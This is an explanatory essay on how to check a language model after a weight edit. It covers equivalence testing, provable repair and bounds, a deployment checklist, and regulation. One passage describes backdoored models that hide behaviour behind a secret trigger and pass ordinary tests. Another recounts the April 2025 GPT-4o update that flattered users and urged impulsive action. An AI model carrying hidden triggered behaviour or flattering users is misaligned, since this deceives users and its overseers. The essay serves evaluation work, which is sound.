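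To show that two models are equivalent, a tester has to choose a margin m, the largest difference in accuracy that would not matter. The standard method is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject a loss of m or more and the other to reject a gain of m or more. Both rejections are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely between −m and +m.

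In the example with 40 flips in each direction, the interval is

0 ± 1.645 · √(0.08 / 1,000) = ±1.5 points

so the two models are equivalent within two points but not within one.

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. If the models really are equally accurate and a share d of the items flips in correctness, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

With d = 0.08, a margin of two points needs 1,237 questions, and a margin of one point needs 4,947. The number depends on how often items flip, not directly on how hard they are. For compressed models, Singh estimates that a two-point margin typically takes 2,164 questions on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

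Developers seldom do this. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none used a margin set in advance. In the larger of his two collections of published results, 69% of the comparisons were too small to show either a significant difference or equivalence within two points.

Two models can have equivalent accuracy even when many answers flip, because the flips can cancel out. In Rane's main test, 8-bit storage passed the accuracy check with an equivalence margin of one point because it corrected 63 answers and broke 61, compared with the original model's first run. His procedure therefore also requires that the flip rate exceed the noise floor by no more than half a point, and it returns "inconclusive" when there isn't enough data to tell. 8-bit storage fails this second requirement.

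### What random prompts can't reach

A larger random sample can rule out lower rates of side effects, but it can't rule out side effects entirely. A side effect that appears on one prompt in a million has only a 0.1% chance of turning up in 1,000 prompts. Testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens.

A tester who knows which prompts an edit is likely to affect badly can sample from those prompts. If one user prompt in 10,000 mentions the Louvre, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none that do. If the tester instead draws 1,000 prompts that mention the Louvre and finds no changes, the rate of changes among such prompts is below 0.3%. Changed answers about the Louvre then affect at most about 3 in 10 million of all user prompts. This limit doesn't cover changes to other prompts, which need their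 own sample.

Sampling like this works only if the tester can guess the condition that triggers the behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained models to mention a topic only after a secret code, and these models would pass almost any sample of ordinary prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no practical test will detect.

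A hidden change can be unintentional. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) study edits meant to remove a skill from a small network. They prove that no fixed set of test inputs can confirm the removal, and neither can a fixed rule that picks each input based on the earlier answers.

The proof builds a counterexample. Suppose an edit has removed the skill and passed every test. Because the number of test inputs is finite, there are gaps between them along one coordinate of the input. Three extra neurons can add a bump to the output that rises and falls inside one of these gaps and is zero everywhere else. The new network passes every test because its answers on the test inputs are unchanged, but it still has the skill on inputs inside the gap. The same bump could also change an answer that the edit was supposed to preserve.

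In one of their examples, an edited network passed tests on 40,401 evenly spaced inputs and 300 random ones, but a program that checks all possible inputs at once found one where the skill survived. They also looked for such cases in small networks they had trained in the ordinary way, and found three. All three were in networks with four or five inputs, and in each the skill survived in less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

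The theorem doesn't cover random testing or methods that examine the weights. By the rule of three, a random test would need about two million inputs for a 95% chance of hitting a region of that size, and more for a smaller one. Whether that much testing is worth the effort depends on who uses the model, because ordinary users may never reach such a region but an attacker can search for it.

### Can a proof replace sampling?

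*Provable repair* computes a weight change that is guaranteed to produce specified outputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) start with a list of inputs and the output wanted for each, then look for the smallest change to one layer that produces all of those outputs.

Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive. Changing a weight can change both how strongly such a neuron responds and which inputs it responds to, so the network's output can change abruptly. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are active. The second copy computes the output, and only its weights change. The output for any input then depends linearly on the changes to one layer, and standard software can find the smallest changes that produce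 the intended behaviour.

In their example, a tiny network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repair should move the first output to between −1 and −0.8, and the second to between −0.2 and 0. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the changes to three of the weights, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5d₁

−1 − 1.5d₁ + 1.5d₂ + d₃

The first requirement means d₁ must be at least 0.6. The smallest total change that meets both requirements is then d₁ = 0.6, d₂ ≈ 1.13 and d₃ = 0.

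The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. At the unlisted input 0.9, this repair lowers the output by 0.54. A tester can add inputs whose outputs should stay the same, but this extends the guarantee only to the inputs added.

For some networks, the list can include infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clear picture of a digit and a foggy one. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired digit classifiers, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. Llama 3 8B has about 11,000 times as many weights as SqueezeNet.

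In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend provable repair to two transformers that classify text. They edit the layer just before the final one, using a *repair set* of inputs to correct and a *remain set* whose classifications must stay the same. Their calculation treats the network as approximately linear, so they repeat it in small steps and check the result on the real network. Every input in both sets was classified as required.

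This guarantee covers fewer side effects than it seems to. If the layer is hard to repair, the method first fine-tunes it briefly, and the remain set uses the classifications from *after* that step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover side effects of the fine-tuning, and a tester would have to compare the repaired model with the original to find them.

Uddin and colleagues prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a continuous region. They have done this for small networks, including a small standard transformer. The proof also needs an exact definition of the skill, which is possible for a toy task but harder for "helps someone build a weapon" or "tells users what they want to hear". AlphaEdit works on large language models, but it guarantees only the output of one matrix for certain keys.

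### Why a small weight change guarantees so little

It might seem enough to prove that an edit is small. Let ΔW be the change to a matrix and ‖ΔW‖ the most by which it can stretch a vector. For a key k, the layer's output then moves by at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k‖. Each later layer can enlarge that difference, up to a limit called its Lipschitz constant. With m later layers, the bound is

change in the final output ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k‖ · L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₘ

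A transformer layer adds its result to the state it received, so the usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of the added part. If that part's constant is 0.5 in each of 20 later layers, the product is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. By this bound, a change of 0.01 in the edited layer's output could move the final token scores by about 33. If the top token leads by 2, the bound allows almost any answer to change.

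The real change is usually much smaller, because the bound assumes that every layer stretches the difference as much as it can. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each can stretch a vector by a factor of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100, but applying both layers leaves every vector unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues avoid most of this problem because only one layer comes after the edited one. They use the bound to guarantee that each repaired classification won't change under small disturbances. But the guarantee covers disturbances to the numbers that enter the edited layer, so it can't be used to tell which rewordings of a sentence are safe. ROME edits a layer in the middle of the model, so the product has many more factors.

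*BlockCert* (2025) certifies its results only for a chosen set of prompts, not for the worst case, and suggests that such certificates could be used to bound the side effects of ROME or MEMIT edits. Uddin and colleagues object that this kind of bound limits how far the outputs move but doesn't show what they become. A small shift can produce a wrong answer when two answers are nearly tied, and a large shift can leave every answer the same. Like an ordinary test, the certificate also doesn't cover users whose prompts are unlike the chosen ones.

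## What should be checked before an edited model is deployed?

No test can rule out every side effect, so a team deploying an edited model has to decide in advance which changes to look for and how much damage to accept. In an invented example, a travel company runs a chat assistant on an open model with 8 billion weights. The Delorme Museum has moved from Lyon to Marseille, but the assistant still sends customers to Lyon, so an engineer corrects this with a ROME edit. The table gives a procedure for deciding whether to release the edited model.

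| Step | Failure it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the scope and the implied facts | Tests that penalise correct changes or overlook contradictions | Implications that nobody thought of |
| 2. Fix the thresholds | A team that explains away a bad result | Damage below a threshold that is too loose |
| 3. Measure the noise floor | Random variation that looks like a side effect | Changes smaller than the noise |
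| 4. Test near, far and implied facts in free generation | Wrong answers about the museum, its neighbours or other subjects | Wrong answers to prompts unlike the test prompts |
| 5. Run ability and safety tests | A lost skill or weaker refusals | Losses in anything without a test |
| 6. Search for unlisted changes | Drift in style or subject matter | Rare changes, and those with an unusual trigger |
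| 7. Test the cumulative model | Damage that builds up over many edits | Damage that appears only after the next edit |
| 8. Release in stages and keep the old weights | Faults that appear only in real use | Faults that neither customers nor reviewers notice |

### Before anyone sees the edited model's answers

The engineer's request changes one city, but the team's list for step 1 is longer:

- *Should change*: the museum's city, its nearest airport, and lists of museums to visit in Lyon or Marseille.
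- *Should stay the same*: the museum's country, its founder, and its location in 2015.
- *Needs its own correction*: the opening hours, the ticket price and the architect of the new building, because nobody can work these out from the new city.

Testers can easily forget to check where the model says the museum was in 2015. ROME ties its change to the museum's name, so the edited model will probably place the museum in Marseille in the past as well as the present.

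For step 2, the team might require, for example, that at least 95% of answers about the location contain "Marseille", and that the 90% confidence interval for each ability test score fall within two points of the original model's score. A company whose model is used for advice on medicines should set much stricter limits.

*Keel* (2026), a method in which AI editors rewrite the weights of a model that handles both images and text, has a preset test of this kind. Several editors work independently, and a program compares each edited model with the original on 1,000 questions that no editor has seen, using the same random seeds. An edit passes if it reduces the share of answers that are cut short by more than twice the standard error and also raises accuracy by any amount. Suppose that 60 answers that were cut short are now complete, and 20 that were complete are now cut short. The share falls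 by 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9, so the edit clearly meets the first requirement.

The accuracy requirement is much weaker. If 8% of the answers flip, an edit that lowers true accuracy by half a percentage point will still appear to raise it on a 1,000-question test about a quarter of the time. The program then keeps the most accurate of the passing edits, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. A team that chooses between edits this way should test the chosen edit again on new questions.

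Step 3 needs two kinds of run. The first uses batch-invariant software, or repeats each model's run several times, to show which changes come from the edit. In the second, the team should ask the important questions many times with the customers' settings, which make the assistant choose its words partly at random. With these settings, the same prompt can produce contradictory facts, as Pinter and Elhadad point out in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (2023). If 18 of 20 answers give Marseille and two give Lyon, about one customer in ten will be sent to the wrong city, although the model might still pass a test that always takes the most probable word.

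### Testing the edited model

The prompts for step 4 should come from real customer conversations where possible, with the company's standing instructions in place. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) argues that searching the model's own text for the exact answer is perhaps the most valid test, since deployed models generate text, and reports that the search rarely missed a correct answer. But the search can accept a wrong answer, so someone has to read a sample of them. For example, if the correct answer is "Marseille", the search would accept "The museum moved from Marseille to Lyon".

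The near questions cover other museums in both cities, museums with similar names, and other facts about the Delorme. Some should use negation, such as "The Delorme Museum is not in the city of". Others should mention the Delorme and then change the subject, because an edit can affect the rest of a conversation even when answers about related facts seem unaffected.

The far questions should include some about obscure subjects. Pinter and Elhadad cite evidence that popular facts are harder to edit out of a model than obscure ones. If so, an edit disturbs obscure facts more easily, and testers are also less likely to check them. This matters to a travel company, whose customers ask about village churches as well as the Eiffel Tower.

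Some customers will ask for a three-day itinerary, or paste in an old one and ask for an update. *DocMEdit* (2025), which tests editing on whole documents, found that editing was less effective with longer inputs and more facts. The errors included invented additions, unexpected style changes and failures to apply the new fact. The team should therefore test whole itineraries as well as single questions.

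For step 5, general exam questions are less useful than tests of the assistant's own tasks. It has to write booking requests that the company's software can read, answer in several languages, keep track of long conversations and refuse harmful requests. If the edited model refuses harmful requests less reliably, the team should reject the edit whatever the cause. A control edit can then show whether the team needs a different editing method.

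For step 6, the team can run Pope and colleagues' procedure on the company's own prompts, which might reveal that the assistant now recommends Marseille to people who asked about the Alps. Staff who know the assistant well should also spend time talking to it.

Suppose the Delorme edit is the company's 41st. Step 7 tests the model with all 41 edits and compares it with both the last release and the original. If each of ten releases loses half a point, each stays within two points of the previous release, but the total loss is five points. *Keel* includes a small version of this step. If its two best edits change separate parts of the network, a program also tests them together and keeps the combination only if it passes and is more accurate.

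The tests should also use the exact file the company will deploy. If the company compresses the model after editing it, rounding may erase part of a small weight change.

In step 8, the company sends a small share of questions to the edited model. Suppose customers ask 200,000 questions a week and the edited model answers 1% of them, or 2,000 in the first week. If reviewers compare all 2,000 answers with the original model's and find none that is worse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of worse answers. After a full release, there could still be up to 300 worse answers a week. The company should keep the original model ready to run, so that it can switch back without computing how to undo the edit.

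### A harmful update that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Although this was not a weight edit, OpenAI ran many of the same kinds of checks that an edited model needs.

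OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the results of those checks:

- The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy was not something they had been told to look for.
- No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

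OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions. It started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault, because users may approve of a model more as it becomes more sycophantic. Similarly, a customer of the travel company who is about to visit the wrong city may be satisfied with the answer. The reviewers in step 8 therefore need evidence other than ratings, such as corrections in later messages and requests for refunds.

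The case also supports testing the model with all its changes combined. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company's post gives no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests, let some users volunteer to try a model before its release, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also concluded that no launch is "small". According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them sent only one message a week, a fault affecting one prompt in a million would appear about 500 times a week.

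### Would another kind of correction be better?

These checks are a lot of work to correct one answer about a museum, and they are harder to justify because there are other ways to correct it. Pinter and Elhadad argue against relying on editing to fix factual errors in deployed models, but they accept it for safer uses, such as studying how a model works.

"Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon: Should We Edit Models?" gives scale as one reason against editing. It puts the number of notable facts at over 100 million and argues that news changes facts faster than anyone could edit them. That figure actually counts the items in Wikidata, most of which have several facts each, so the true number is higher. A company that edits only the facts it finds important also introduces a bias towards certain subjects.

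They also doubt that edits can keep a model consistent. In older systems that store facts as logical statements, working out everything a new fact changes is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They conclude that editing will handle the consequences of a new fact only approximately, and will probably miss the rare ones.

Other errors have no correct answer to insert. If a user asks which government agency faked the moon landing, the model should challenge the question rather than name a different agency. Pinter and Elhadad's broadest objection is that language models learn to produce plausible text, including popular falsehoods, and that editing encourages people to trust the models as a store of facts.

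These are good reasons not to use editing as the general way to keep a model up to date, but they are weaker reasons not to make a single correction. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can be easy in a particular case, and the team could list the main consequences of the Delorme's move on one page. The objection about trust still applies, because customers who get the right city may assume that the opening hours are right too.

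Supporters of editing propose a narrower use for it. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) lists private, incorrect, outdated, biased and harmful information as targets, and gives the cost of retraining as a reason to edit. In *FAME*, Zeng, Shan and colleagues (2024) give the same reason, but object that most test sets contain invented facts in a single format, which leaves the methods' practical value in doubt.

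The case for editing is strongest when the alternatives are too slow or can't do the job. An error may need fixing before the next training run. A model on a phone may have no connection to a database. If a model has memorised someone's private details, adding a correct record elsewhere doesn't remove them from its weights. An edit may not remove them either, since suppressing them for one wording of a prompt can leave them accessible through another. Before relying on such an edit, a team should have people try to extract the information.

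For the Delorme, the company has at least four alternatives.

With retrieval, the company stores museum locations in a database, and the assistant looks them up before answering. Pinter and Elhadad prefer this approach. Staff can correct one record without changing any weights, and the assistant can cite its source. But Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge that the model may still answer from its weights. In one benchmark of questions about current events, GPT-3 often used the retrieved information properly but also often repeated outdated facts. The search can also fail, because a question about what to see in Lyon may not retrieve the record of a museum in Marseille.

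Adding a line to the prompt is the quickest correction, and OpenAI used standing instructions this way before it restored the old GPT-4o. But every correction takes up space in every conversation, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* warns that researchers have hardly explored the side effects of this approach.

*A separate memory.* *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) compares GRACE with two methods that change the original weights. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact:

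| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 3.4 | 100 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 46.7 | 95.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.1 | 62.6 | 98.6 |
| GRACE | 99.6 | 3.8 | 98.6 |

GRACE matched AlphaEdit on locality, but on reworded prompts it hardly improved on the unedited model. This is a serious weakness in a customer-facing assistant, because customers seldom use the engineer's exact words. Other memory-based methods match questions to edits more flexibly, but risk matching the wrong ones.

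Further training on corrected text could update the museum's city along with related facts, such as its airport and the lists of attractions. But it changes far more of the model than an edit does, and the GPT-4o update shows that it needs equally careful checks. Pinter and Elhadad say that continual training has many of the same evaluation problems as editing, including the risk that the model forgets other things.

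The company should probably start with the database record and add a line to the prompt if the assistant still gives Lyon. A weight edit is worth considering only if tests show that the assistant still gives Lyon despite both. Steps 1 to 4 and step 8 are useful whichever correction the company chooses.

### What the rules ask of a modified model

Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it and publishing a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train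 the original.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The travel company's edit is far below both thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so an edit that processes 10,000 tokens on a model with 8 billion weights takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. The company would have to make about 70 million such edits to reach the lower threshold.

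The Commission chose computation as its measure because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and because modifications typically involve training on additional data. But a weight edit can change a model's behaviour significantly with negligible computation. In one case, a single ROME edit made GPT-J produce meaningless text.

Such an edit could still count as a significant change in principle, since the one-third criterion is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the criterion as the deciding test. It also describes the guidelines as not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The Commission says in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and that its approach may change.

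A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. If it modifies a model with systemic risk, it must also evaluate the result and reduce its risks. The threshold doesn't apply to a developer that edits its own model. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), later changes by the original provider count as part of the same model's life cycle, so its existing duties continue.

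The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to medical devices according to what each change does. A manufacturer applying to sell a device that uses AI can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

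Much of the protocol would suit a weight edit. The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria in advance, keeps test data separate from development data, and checks that the device still meets the specifications the change was not meant to affect. It compares the modified device with the original and the previous version, and assesses the changes individually and together. If the device fails a criterion for reasons connected with the plan and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records it and does not release the change.

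A change outside the plan will probably need a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, however little computation it took. The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. It also covers when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Like the Commission's guidelines, the FDA's recommendations are not binding.

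OpenAI's commitments after the GPT-4o rollback also concern behaviour, and they apply to minor updates as well as major ones. But they cover only OpenAI's own launches, so they don't bind a business that edits an open model. Neither the Commission's one-third criterion nor the FDA's guidance would require the travel company to test its assistant before it directs customers to Marseille.
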